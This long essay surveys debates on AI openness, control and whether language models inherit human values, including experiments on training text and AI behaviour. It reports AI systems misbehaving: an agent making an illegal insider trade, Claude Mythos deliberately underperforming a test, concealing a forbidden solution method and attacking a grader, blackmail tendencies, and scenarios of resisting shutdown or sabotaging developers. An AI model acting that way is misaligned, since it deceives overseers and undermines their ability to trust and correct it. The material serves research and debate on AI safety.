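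Alexander also objected that asking who will use a superintelligence assumes somebody can control it. Google Maps occasionally tells people to drive off a cliff, and Google then patches it. Alexander, like Bostrom, expected superintelligent machines to protect their goals, so a machine more powerful than its makers might resist being patched. He wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to control the first superintelligence, we should "cry tears of joy", because that would be better than we have any right to expect. Giving everybody a copy prevents one person from monopolizing a useful machine, but does not make it controllable.

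Alexander agrees that openness makes sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control. In a differently worded version on the Future of Life Institute's website, he says outright that he thinks we live in a world where progress is fast and control is hard. Progress since then has been rapid, but no AI has gone from the level of a cow to superhuman ability in a month, which was his example of a hard takeoff. He says little about a world where progress is fairly gradual but control is still hard. Openness is more useful in that world than he allows, because outsiders can study the faults of weak systems before anyone builds strong ones.

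He may also have been too relaxed about monopoly. He expected governments to break up any company that grew too powerful, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. Breaking up companies does not help if the monopolist is a government. Alexander pointed out that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons, but this is a single case, and it includes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he had just mentioned.

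Musk received the essay on 2 January 2016 and forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely accepted it. He replied that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He wrote that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that sharing was the right strategy for now, partly because it attracted recruits. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

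Sutskever's remark about hardware also exposes a weakness in Alexander's story of the Model T bomb. The bomb needs no scarce ingredient, but training a leading AI system takes enormous computing power, so most people who read a published algorithm could do little with it. Publishing a finished model is closer to the story, because its maker has already done the expensive training.

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied by publishing the exchange with Sutskever and saying that its mission had never implied giving away the most advanced AI (OpenAI, 2024). It said it was keeping its promise by making its tools widely available, including a free version.

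### What openness does to a race

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats the subject more systematically. He separates the control problem, how to design AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to ensure that people with such AI use it for the common good. He uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and ideas promptly. He thinks openness would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself, but he expects it to make the control problem worse.

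When every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data set them apart, so the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagines a safety method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer a year ahead could use the method and keep its lead, but one only a month ahead would lose first place, perhaps to somebody less careful. The leader faces the same choice between safety and staying ahead if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

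On recent figures, no developer could pause for those six months and keep its lead. The best model typically stays in front for about seven weeks, and models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the closed ones by about four months. If a leading company stopped for six months while others continued, it would end up about two months behind the best open models. The open developers might slow down without the leader's work to learn from, but the leader could hardly count on that.

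The risk that someone will go ahead without adequate safeguards also grows with the number of competing developers. Suppose that each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all of them wait is then 59 per cent with five developers and 12 per cent with twenty. Bostrom likewise says that a large enough pool will contain at least one team willing to proceed.

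*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* uses this argument against OpenAI itself. The essay argues that however dangerous Google's laboratory DeepMind might have been on its own, a close competitor makes it more dangerous, and that publishing results helps others who may care less about safety join the race.

Bostrom also doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check, as Altman had suggested. If developers build on the same published code, their systems may all have the same flaw and fail together. Even a stable balance among AIs might do little for people. He notes that competition among modern humans did not help the other human-like species that shared the planet with them. The shared flaw is the more serious problem for the integration argument. Kurzweil wanted many makers so that no single mistake would matter too much, but openness encourages them to use the same design.

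Yet Bostrom makes a good case for openness. Developers learn quickly whether their AI is capable, because it either performs the task or does not, but they get much less feedback about whether it is safe. They can therefore deceive themselves more easily about safety, and outsiders are well placed to correct them. Safety is also a public good, so outsiders without a financial stake are relatively more likely to work on it. And developers who expect to share the benefits of AI whoever builds it have less reason to hurry.

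The last of these benefits requires a promise others can rely on. Bostrom considers a project that stays open while AI is weak and closes at the critical stage, which is roughly what Sutskever had proposed in his email. Such a project might avoid helping a careless rival then. But if it can close at any time, its early openness does not commit it to sharing anything later.

Bostrom favours sharing safety techniques and being open about goals and governance, so that outsiders can contribute and object. He is much more cautious about sharing code and scientific results. A company could follow this advice by publishing its safety tests and the rules it gives its models while keeping the models themselves private.

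### The case for open weights

By the 2020s the argument had shifted from releasing code to releasing weights, the numbers a model learns in training. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known case for releasing AI models openly in a July 2024 letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and would cause fewer accidents, because many people could examine them. He expected large institutions to use their greater computing power to check smaller bad actors who deliberately misused the models. He doubted that secrecy would keep models from hostile states, which could steal the files. Meta also had a commercial reason to release its models, since its business did not depend on selling access to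 them.

Zuckerberg's answer to Dr. Evil is better than Altman's in one respect, because it requires only that the institutions defending everyone else have more computers, not that most people be good. Even that may not be enough in fields where attack is much cheaper than defence. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that costs little to engineer but that nobody can afford to protect the natural world against. Each additional person able to make it raises the chance that somebody will release it, by accident or on purpose.

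In 2015, Goertzel, who was developing an open-source AI called OpenCog, focused on the political case. He used the term "vanguardism" for the belief that only a small and unusually rational elite can safely build friendly AI. He also quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the idea of reserving AI research for a chosen few "the highway to tyranny", because people with guns and money would control the few. Goertzel admitted that someone could use open code to build killer robots. He guessed that several AIs in different places would prevent disasters better than a single project, but he called this open to debate.

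Cascio had used open-source software to argue in 2004 that many readers would find more flaws. The comparison is weaker for model weights, because a programmer can read source code and often see what is wrong with it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Open weights still help by letting researchers run experiments, including on a model's internal workings, that a company might not permit on a closed model. However, flaws in an open model are harder to repair, because a company can correct or withdraw a closed model for all of its users but cannot reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

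### Who uses, holds, trains and decides

People on both sides use "distributed" for four different things: who uses AI, who holds a model's weights, who can train a leading model, and who decides its values. One of these can be widely distributed while another is not.

Kurzweil's figure of one or two billion hands was accurate as a count of users, since OpenAI alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. But all of them depend on models that one company controls and can change for everybody at once. As OpenAI gains users, AI becomes more widely distributed in Kurzweil's sense, but OpenAI also becomes more powerful.

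Anyone may hold the weights of an open model. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that open models lagged the leading models by four months. That lag equals 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

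The general gap may also be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private test results and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference could arise because testers often run open models through outside providers, which may degrade their performance. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth in revenue.

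Very few organizations can train a leading model from scratch. OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million. By early 2017 they had realized that they would need vast computing power, and they came to expect costs of billions of dollars a year. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending between them, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of that pays for running models and for ordinary cloud computing rather than for training. Still, a developer competing at the frontier has to own computing facilities on this scale or rent them from somebody who does.

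Bostrom expected openness about algorithms to make computing power more important, which would favour governments and people who were already rich. In 2017 he regarded computing power as fairly widely distributed, and he thought a single company was more likely to make a critical discovery than to control most of the world's computers. The spending plans make such control look less remote. If computing power is now the main obstacle, publishing more algorithms will mostly help the few organizations with enough hardware to use them.

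There is no comparable figure for who decides a model's values. OpenAI's founders had trouble with this question from the start. Three days before OpenAI was announced, Musk drafted a sentence saying that AI should evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". Altman left the phrase out of his revision an hour later, and neither man had proposed a way to find out what humanity desired. In practice, the company that trains a model chooses what to reward in training, and users can adjust the result only within limits it sets. People who hold open weights can change much more, but they start with the values the base model already has.

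The integration argument requires influence over an AI's values to be widely distributed. A billion people can use an AI every week and influence its values only as customers. Open weights give technically skilled people more influence, but mainly over their own copies. They also let more people make a model worse. A model that someone has retrained to help with fraud is also a product of a decentralized society, and it reflects the values of one of that society's members.

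### Restricted release

OpenAI's practice now differs greatly from Altman's answer about Dr. Evil. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. A model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation.

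OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company designed its additional safety work to stop malicious users and to prevent the model from taking unauthorized actions on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

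In 2015 Altman expected that many AIs, held by many people, would restrain an attacker. That approach, like Cascio's openness, works badly when an attack spreads faster than the fix. If selected defenders get the tools first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

They may not have long. If open models also lag by four months in hacking, people could download one as capable as Astra around the beginning of 2027, or around April if the true gap is almost twice as large. These dates are rough, because Epoch's index measures general ability and the developers of open models might hold back one with dangerous skills. But restricting one company's model cannot protect anyone for long if others release an equally capable one.

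Zuckerberg's letter appeared two years before Astra, but open-weight developers can use his arguments to answer this kind of release. A hospital or town water company that is not on OpenAI's list faces the same attackers as the organizations on it, but has weaker tools to defend itself. If a hostile state steals the model, OpenAI will have kept it only from people who obey the restriction. OpenAI also has a financial interest in the arrangement, since Fortune reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

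These are good reasons to give more defenders access, but they do not justify immediately releasing the weights of a model like Astra. Attackers would get the same tools on the same day, and nobody could take them back. A company can add hospitals to its list of approved users without giving every user a copy of the weights.

The list also bears on Kurzweil's remark that governance and social institutions matter most. At Asilomar, people from across a profession discussed its dangers and agreed on guidelines. For Astra, OpenAI set the threshold, judged that its own model had crossed it, and chose which organizations would get full access.

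## Human text as a new route for values, 2020 to 2026

A language model learns a great deal before the company training it starts rewarding its replies. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict how text continues, using a vast body of mostly human writing. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of document. In post-training, the company turns the base model into an assistant by showing it good replies and rewarding the replies the company prefers.

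Some researchers believe that pretraining passes on values as well as the knowledge that Kurzweil expected machines to gain by reading. They argue that a machine must model what people want and consider right in order to predict what they will write, and that post-training can build on those models. The strongest version of this view, "alignment by default", holds that ordinary training will produce systems with at least partly human values, without any special solution to the alignment problem.

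### From prediction to character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example that one of Anthropic's base models helped to write. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. She doesn't know that David has been pursuing the same job for months. He has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

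To continue this story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It also has to represent the norm that friends owe each other help, since David has no dilemma without it. Even the lukewarm reference takes some social knowledge, because it lets David hurt Linda's chances without openly refusing her.

None of this makes the model loyal or disloyal, and it could equally well write a David who withdraws his own application. Suppose David asks an AI assistant to draft the reference and mentions that he wants the job himself. A base model might continue the conversation with an assistant who helps him hurt Linda's chances, or with one who suggests that he tell her about the conflict. If the company rewards the second kind of reply often enough, the model will usually reply as an honest adviser would. The trainers don't have to define loyalty or a conflict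 of interest, because the model already represents both.

This would get around part of Yudkowsky's objection that human value is too complex for any short formula. People would only have to pick out something the model had already learned, rather than write down all of human value themselves.

### Wentworth's estimate

John Wentworth examined this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020), two years before ChatGPT. He imagined a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, so it would contain their values, but nobody could find them among the molecules. Wentworth concluded that predictive power is not enough and that training also needs a way to point to the part of the model that represents human values.

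Real neural networks are easier to work with than Wentworth's simulation. Many represent a tree by a single neuron, or by a simple pattern across a few, although nobody designed them to. He explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no difference to anything far away, and a network with limited capacity has no room to track it. He thought human values were probably part of a similar summary of human beings, and gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent those values simply.

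Wentworth had greater doubts about the next step, because data about what humans want is only a stand-in for it. For instance, raters may approve of an answer because it sounds confident. A system that understood the raters perfectly could earn more reward by exploiting their mistakes than by being useful. He hoped that a system might instead reuse the concept of human values it already had, because that would be easier than working out how the raters go wrong. The data would have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the raters' habits. He warned that there might be no data that met both conditions, and put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent.

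Multiplying his two estimates gives between 7 and 14 per cent, in line with his overall figure of about 10 per cent. He cut this to perhaps half for the long run, because people would have to trust the first aligned systems to design their successors without a sure way to check that those first systems were aligned. The failure he most expected was deception, which need not be deliberate, because people who keep whichever systems seem to work will select for the appearance of working.

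Wentworth's numbers are guesses. He thought it fairly likely that a machine would learn what humans value, but unlikely that training would then make it act on that knowledge.

### The case that AI is easy to control

By 2023 people could talk to language models and see how they behaved, and some researchers became much more optimistic. Quintin Pope argued in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that AI systems would occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, partly because they learn from human writing. This adds detail to Goertzel's complaint that minds made and taught by humans are not random. Pope and Nora Belrose later put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent in their essay "AI is easy to control".

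Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) quotes Pope and Belrose's main arguments. They argued that parents can shape a child only from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, yet most children absorb the values of their culture pretty well. Developers have far better tools, because they can adjust any number in a network, control all its input, and repeat an experiment as often as they like, wiping the network's memory each time. Pope and Belrose also argued that training would remove a secret plan to kill people, because each adjustment tends to break up circuits that don't improve performance and reuse them for something that does.

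Byrnes thinks the comparison with children overstates the influence of parents. He thinks children become kind mainly because evolution gave them drives such as compassion, and that nobody yet knows how those drives work in enough detail to program them. This objection weakens the comparison more than the claim about text because, as Byrnes points out, people imitate one another because they want to, whereas a base model imitates human writing automatically. It can reproduce the words of a considerate adult without having the drives that made the adult considerate.

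His more serious objection is that the essay relies on facts about language models and would not apply to AI trained in some other way. He expects the most powerful future systems to work more like brains, with desires that are separate from expectations and with learning that continues while they think. A person can hold a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. He said many of the optimists' claims seemed plausible for systems trained like today's language models, but so did the more pessimistic accounts.

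The systems' capabilities matter as well as their training. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks, later the first author of the persona selection model, wrote that he too was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans. He was more worried about systems far beyond that level, and was unsure whether the essay covered them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply, points out that first scientific theories seldom survive a hard test, and that people who are wrong about a superintelligence will not get to retrain it and try again.

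### Knowing and caring

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) revisited a story by Yudkowsky that illustrates how much a wish leaves unsaid. You wish for your mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the thing that grants the wish throws her out of it. Barnett noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally follows what people intend, not just what they literally say, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He argued that it was on its way to solving "value identification", the problem of telling good outcomes from bad ones in a form that people can inspect and use. His standard was an ordinary person's judgement, and he explicitly did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes.

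*Alignment is proven tractable* similarly argues that much of the thinking about AI risk before about 2022 assumed that people could not convey their values to a computer at all, and that language models have made this problem tractable but have not solved it.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict human judgements. He thought the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences, and that better prediction did little to help with that. A technical agenda by his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), which Barnett quotes, had given an example from evolution. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasant for the sake of reproduction without deciding that contraceptives are abhorrent.

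Yudkowsky is right that understanding alone does not motivate anyone. But Barnett is right that the order of events has changed. Hibbard's machines were to learn what happiness looks like while still crude. GPT-4 could give sensible moral judgements well before any machine was powerful enough to resist correction, so developers can use those judgements in training. Rob Bensinger, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such language ability so early.

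This helps only if training selects human values over the alternatives. A better model of the world makes both "what people want" and "what will get a high rating" easier to represent and learn, so it does not favour the first over the second. Wentworth had already described this difficulty.

The distinction between knowing and caring is also harder to apply to a base model than to Moravec's household robot, which kept the two in separate software. Byrnes explains that a base model has no built-in difference between expecting the next word and wanting it. If the model predicts that a kind character would offer to help, it writes the offer. It doesn't need a separate wish to be kind, as long as it keeps predicting a kind character.

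### Law's normative prior

Harry Law's essay *Alignment By Default?* (Cosmos Institute, 2026) argues that the classic fears assumed a kind of AI that developers did not build. Bostrom's paperclip machine pursues a goal somebody specified, and could understand human values without being motivated by them. Language models learn by imitating people, and Law thinks this gives them a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how ideas such as help and harm are related. A model picks this up as a by-product of predicting text by people to whom these distinctions mattered. He concludes that we should expect partial alignment by default.

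Law supports this by arguing that a model cannot learn to use words like "promise" and "excuse" well without learning the norms their meaning depends on. Someone who makes a promise commits to something, and someone who makes an excuse accepts a standard and explains why they didn't meet it. Law suggests that a system whose skill consists in applying such norms may be unable to be indifferent to them.

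That last step goes too far. A con man understands exactly what a promise commits people to, and he uses that understanding to get them to rely on his promises. Law considers a related objection, that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well isn't necessarily a saint. He replies that the simulator has absorbed the structure that makes post-training work. His reply explains why post-training has something good to select, but it doesn't show that the selected character will keep its values under pressure.

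Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can consistently accept most of this, because the thesis is only about what is possible, while Law's claim is about what one kind of training usually produces. Law agrees that the thesis is correct in the abstract, and his account of language models illustrates it. He says a small amount of hostile retraining can remove the effects of post-training while the model keeps its understanding of human norms. If so, a system's behavior can change without it losing much of its understanding, so ability and goals can vary separately even in language models.

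The thesis also does not imply that we should have seen more catastrophes by now, although Law says it does. It does not imply anything about how often bad goals occur, and on Bostrom's account a badly aligned system would have reason to cooperate while it was weak. Law has a stronger case when he objects to writers who treat misalignment as the default merely because it is possible. Evidence about actual training should count for more than the range of conceivable minds. Even so, partial alignment may not be enough if human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks.

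Law names two findings that would refute his argument. One is that base models show no greater tendency toward human behaviour when the prompt calls for it. The other is that post-training can align an agent trained without human-made data as easily as it aligns a language model. The second is the better test, because the first mainly tests whether the model knows how people behave.

### Garriga-Alonso's good attractor

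Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, though he says he is "not fully convinced". He compares current models to "the world's smartest 12-year-old", nice and somewhat naive. He believes they learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and that post-training quickly pushes them into a "good attractor", a stable region they tend to return to. An aligned model could then help people align its successor, which would start from much the same place. If he is right, the long run is less worrying than Wentworth thought.

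Garriga-Alonso's thesis is about intent alignment, meaning that a system tries to do what its developer or user wants. One of his examples shows that such a system can still be far from having good values. In an experiment, an AI trading agent was told that its company was under pressure and made an illegal trade on inside information. Garriga-Alonso thinks the agent had correctly guessed what its bosses wanted, and notes that it almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them. This is reassuring about the agent's obedience, but an honest employee would have refused to break the law even if the boss hinted at it.

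He considers the objection that models behave well only because they are still too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide such plans in their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen them planning a takeover there. Law describes attempts at concealment by Anthropic's Claude Mythos that weaken the first half of that answer, though they were not plans to take over. Mythos apparently did worse than it could have on at least one test to look less suspicious. In rare cases, it found an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection.

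### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, all at Anthropic, give the most detailed account of how AI might inherit human values. They do not claim it is original and credit several researchers who had published similar ideas since 2022.

In their account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real and fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Someone who talks to Claude is mainly talking to this character, which is something like a character in a novel, and its traits largely explain how the system behaves. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if it doesn't make sense to attribute them to the network that simulates it.

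This leads to a prediction about training. If a company rewards the reply *y* to a message *x*, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would say *y* in answer to *x*. In the strictest version, training works like updating on evidence:

(new weight of a character) ∝ (old weight) × (probability that this character would reply *y* to *x*)

Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep the developer's instructions secret, and trains it to say that it has none. Suppose also that the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest, and that an honest character would tell this lie once in a thousand times and a dishonest one half the time. After one training example, the odds are about five to one that the Assistant is dishonest. If the company had instead rewarded "I can't share that", which both characters might say equally often, the odds would not have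 changed.

The figures are invented, and Marks and colleagues regard the strict rule as somewhat too strong for the evidence. But the reasoning explains why they advise against training a model to give convenient falsehoods. It also fits a finding known as emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. The context of the training matters too. Praise for playing a bully in a school play, unlike praise for real bullying, teaches a child to act rather than to bully.

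Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour by Claude models. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which said that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. Nothing in Anthropic's training would plausibly have rewarded that goal, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

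These cases show that old text affects how the Assistant describes itself, but they don't show that it affects what the Assistant values. Studies of the networks' internals are stronger evidence because they deal with causes. Researchers have found patterns of activity that appear when a model reads about people who flatter, keep secrets or speak sarcastically. Injecting the same patterns while the Assistant is replying makes it do the same things. Another group found an internal scale on which the Assistant sits close to helpful human professionals, and this scale exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may detect patterns left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make their theory look better supported than it is.

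### Whether anything lies behind the Assistant

The persona selection model explains how a network could acquire a well-meaning character, but it does not settle whether that character is the only part of the system that pursues goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers.

On one extreme view, popularly pictured as an alien monster (the shoggoth) wearing a friendly mask, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them, so it might one day stop playing it. On the opposite view, the network runs the Assistant the way an operating system runs a program, and does not use it for ends of its own. If this is correct, a company that gives the Assistant good intentions has largely solved the problem.

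An intermediate view is that post-training might add a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. A company trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to speak as Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would then deceive its users, but checking each character's honesty would not reveal this, because Bob really doesn't know about the Olympics and Alice is never asked.

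The evidence does not settle which view is right. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly continue text as a base model would, with no sign of a hidden purpose. But Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin toss that would decide which of two tasks the model had to do. It usually predicted the side that led to the task it preferred. Its base model showed no such bias. The preferences therefore affected text outside the Assistant's turns. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text.

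More post-training could reduce the influence of human text on a language model's values. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward, has produced superhuman players of chess and Go from networks that had never seen a human game. Those systems pursue their goals without any human character to draw on. The more companies rely on this method, the more likely a language model is to learn goals that did not come from text.

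Marks and colleagues suggest that training probably favours reusing what a network already has, much as evolution made wings and flippers by adapting the same forelimb. A model that can already simulate thousands of goal-seeking characters has little need to develop a new kind of agent. Companies greatly increased post-training in 2025, and the researchers did not have the impression that their account became a worse guide to AI behaviour. They are less confident about systems that run hundreds of factories or interpret industrial sensors, since no human character has done such work.

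It would not necessarily be a disaster if AI lost its human character. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AI systems with image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make yet can be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI with strange motives might still behave safely, but its safety would not support the claim that AI inherits human values.

### The rest of the inheritance

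Human writing is full of cruelty and deceit, and a model needs to represent both to predict it. Law accepts this and says models inherit "all of us". When a grader rejected Mythos's work on a coding task, the model tried to attack the grader. Law likens this to the shortcuts that desperate professionals take, and recommends the remedies that work on people, such as clearer instructions, better review, and rewards for admitting partial failure. He also cites research on an internal pattern for desperation that Claude acquired largely in pretraining. Strengthening this pattern made Claude more likely to resort to blackmail.

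A familiar vice is probably easier to recognize than an alien goal, because investigators know what to look for, but it isn't necessarily less dangerous. Ambition and resentment have led people to do terrible things with much less power than a superintelligence would have. The remedies Law recommends also depend on a supervisor who can check the work and an employee who needs the job.

Even the people who rely on this inheritance do not want all of it, because some of the better human traits, too, would be awkward in an AI. People who have to work without consent or pay tend to resent it, which most of us would call a sense of justice. Marks and colleagues warn that a model might predict the same resentment in the Assistant, whether or not the system is conscious, and might then sabotage its developer. People also generally don't want to die, but the researchers would like an assistant to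 be comfortable with being switched off or modified. They note that such characters are rare in fiction.

They propose that developers write stories about admirable AIs and include them in training, because stories about machines such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator give a model poor examples of how an AI behaves. They see Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants it to have, as partly an attempt to create an example of an admirable AI.

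### How this differs from Kurzweil's argument

Training on text makes Kurzweil's vague advice to foster good values in society more specific. A model learns in part from what people write about loyalty, punishment, the treatment of the weak, and AI itself.

Human text already exists and can influence machines that remain entirely separate from people, so this route does not depend on Kurzweil's timetable for implants. But the result is weaker than Kurzweil hoped. A merged person would still be someone who had cared about particular things before the merger, whereas the Assistant is a new character that resembles people who care about them.

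The route through human text also does not require many developers or a slow takeoff. A single laboratory working in secret could train on the same books as everyone else, and its system might still have a recognizably human character even if it pulled far ahead of its rivals. This would matter a great deal in the kind of fast takeoff Yudkowsky described, because society would have supplied the values in advance, without needing repeated chances to correct the machine.

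However, a society changes slowly, and its old writing remains in the record. A developer can add thousands of stories to the training text much faster, and then decide which character to reward. Hibbard's question to Kurzweil, "But which of us?", also applies here. Obedient soldiers and discreet servants are as common in literature as honest friends, and a government or company that wanted a soldier or servant could select one from the same text. Pretraining can pass on human values without decentralization, but who controls post-training will still affect which of those values a machine acts on.

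## Experiments on whether learned human values hold, 2023 to 2026

Post-training can only build on what a model already has, so it matters what base models have learned about right and wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four base models on 2,024 everyday moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice. The models labeled each claim true or false without learning from human answers. The method searches for a set of labels in which each is as likely as possible given the others and no two contradict each other.

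For every model, at least 81 per cent of the labels agreed with people's judgements, which was better than chat models did when simply asked. On a second set of questions, the small model Mistral 7B scored 96 per cent on everyday morality but only 60 per cent on which of two experiences was more pleasant. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on that task.

This is good evidence that pretraining passes on knowledge of human norms, but a model could pass the test without following those norms. To find out whether training text affects what a model does, researchers have to change the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

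### Whether pretraining text changes behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the documents about AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI gets a tempting chance to misbehave. In one model's extra documents the AI takes the chance, and in the other's it considers doing so and declines. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, stories and film plots.

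The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The bad option usually helps the AI gain power or avoid being shut down. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios resembling the extra documents | Other scenarios |
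|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more persuasive. The researchers produced about 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario in the first group, so a model could do well there by remembering similar cases. They produced none for the second group, and the model that had read about well-behaved AI did just as well there.

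All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25.

These results support the claim that text shapes behaviour, but not the hope that the existing human record is good enough. Training on what people had written about AI raised the models' rate of bad choices from 31 to 45 per cent. The large improvement came from documents that researchers had commissioned for the purpose. An optimist can fairly reply that this remedy is practical, since it lowered scores on tests of general ability by at most four points and worked nearly as well when the documents appeared only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training.

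It is less clear whether the models would have acted on their answers. A choice between two written options shows what a model predicts an AI would do, and these models were too weak to carry out a long task. The researchers also could not afford to repeat each pretraining run to see how much the results vary by chance.

### A test on a larger model

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tried the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini and compared three versions. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, it trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same number about badly behaved AI, and one on neither set. All three versions then learned to reason through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

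On the original two-option scenarios, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the earlier study. In conversation, the versions that had read either kind of document usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the version that had read neither. When OpenAI gave the three versions tools and tasks, it found no significant difference between them on average.

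Stories about bad AI sometimes improved models' behaviour more than stories about good AI did. Tice and colleagues had found something similar. After post-training, their model trained on text about badly behaved AI made better choices than the one trained only on ordinary text. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes questions of good behaviour more prominent to the model, so that it learns more from later training. It also says the models may just have become better at detecting tests, and neither explanation involves the models absorbing the characters' values.

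OpenAI tried only one set of documents, and its 340 million tokens may have been too few. But the result weakens the most hopeful reading of the smaller study, because good values matter most in realistic tasks.

### Teaching the reasons

A developer can also give a model reasons for the behaviour it wants. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues, working with Anthropic, trained models on documents that discuss a specification, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a smaller set of examples.

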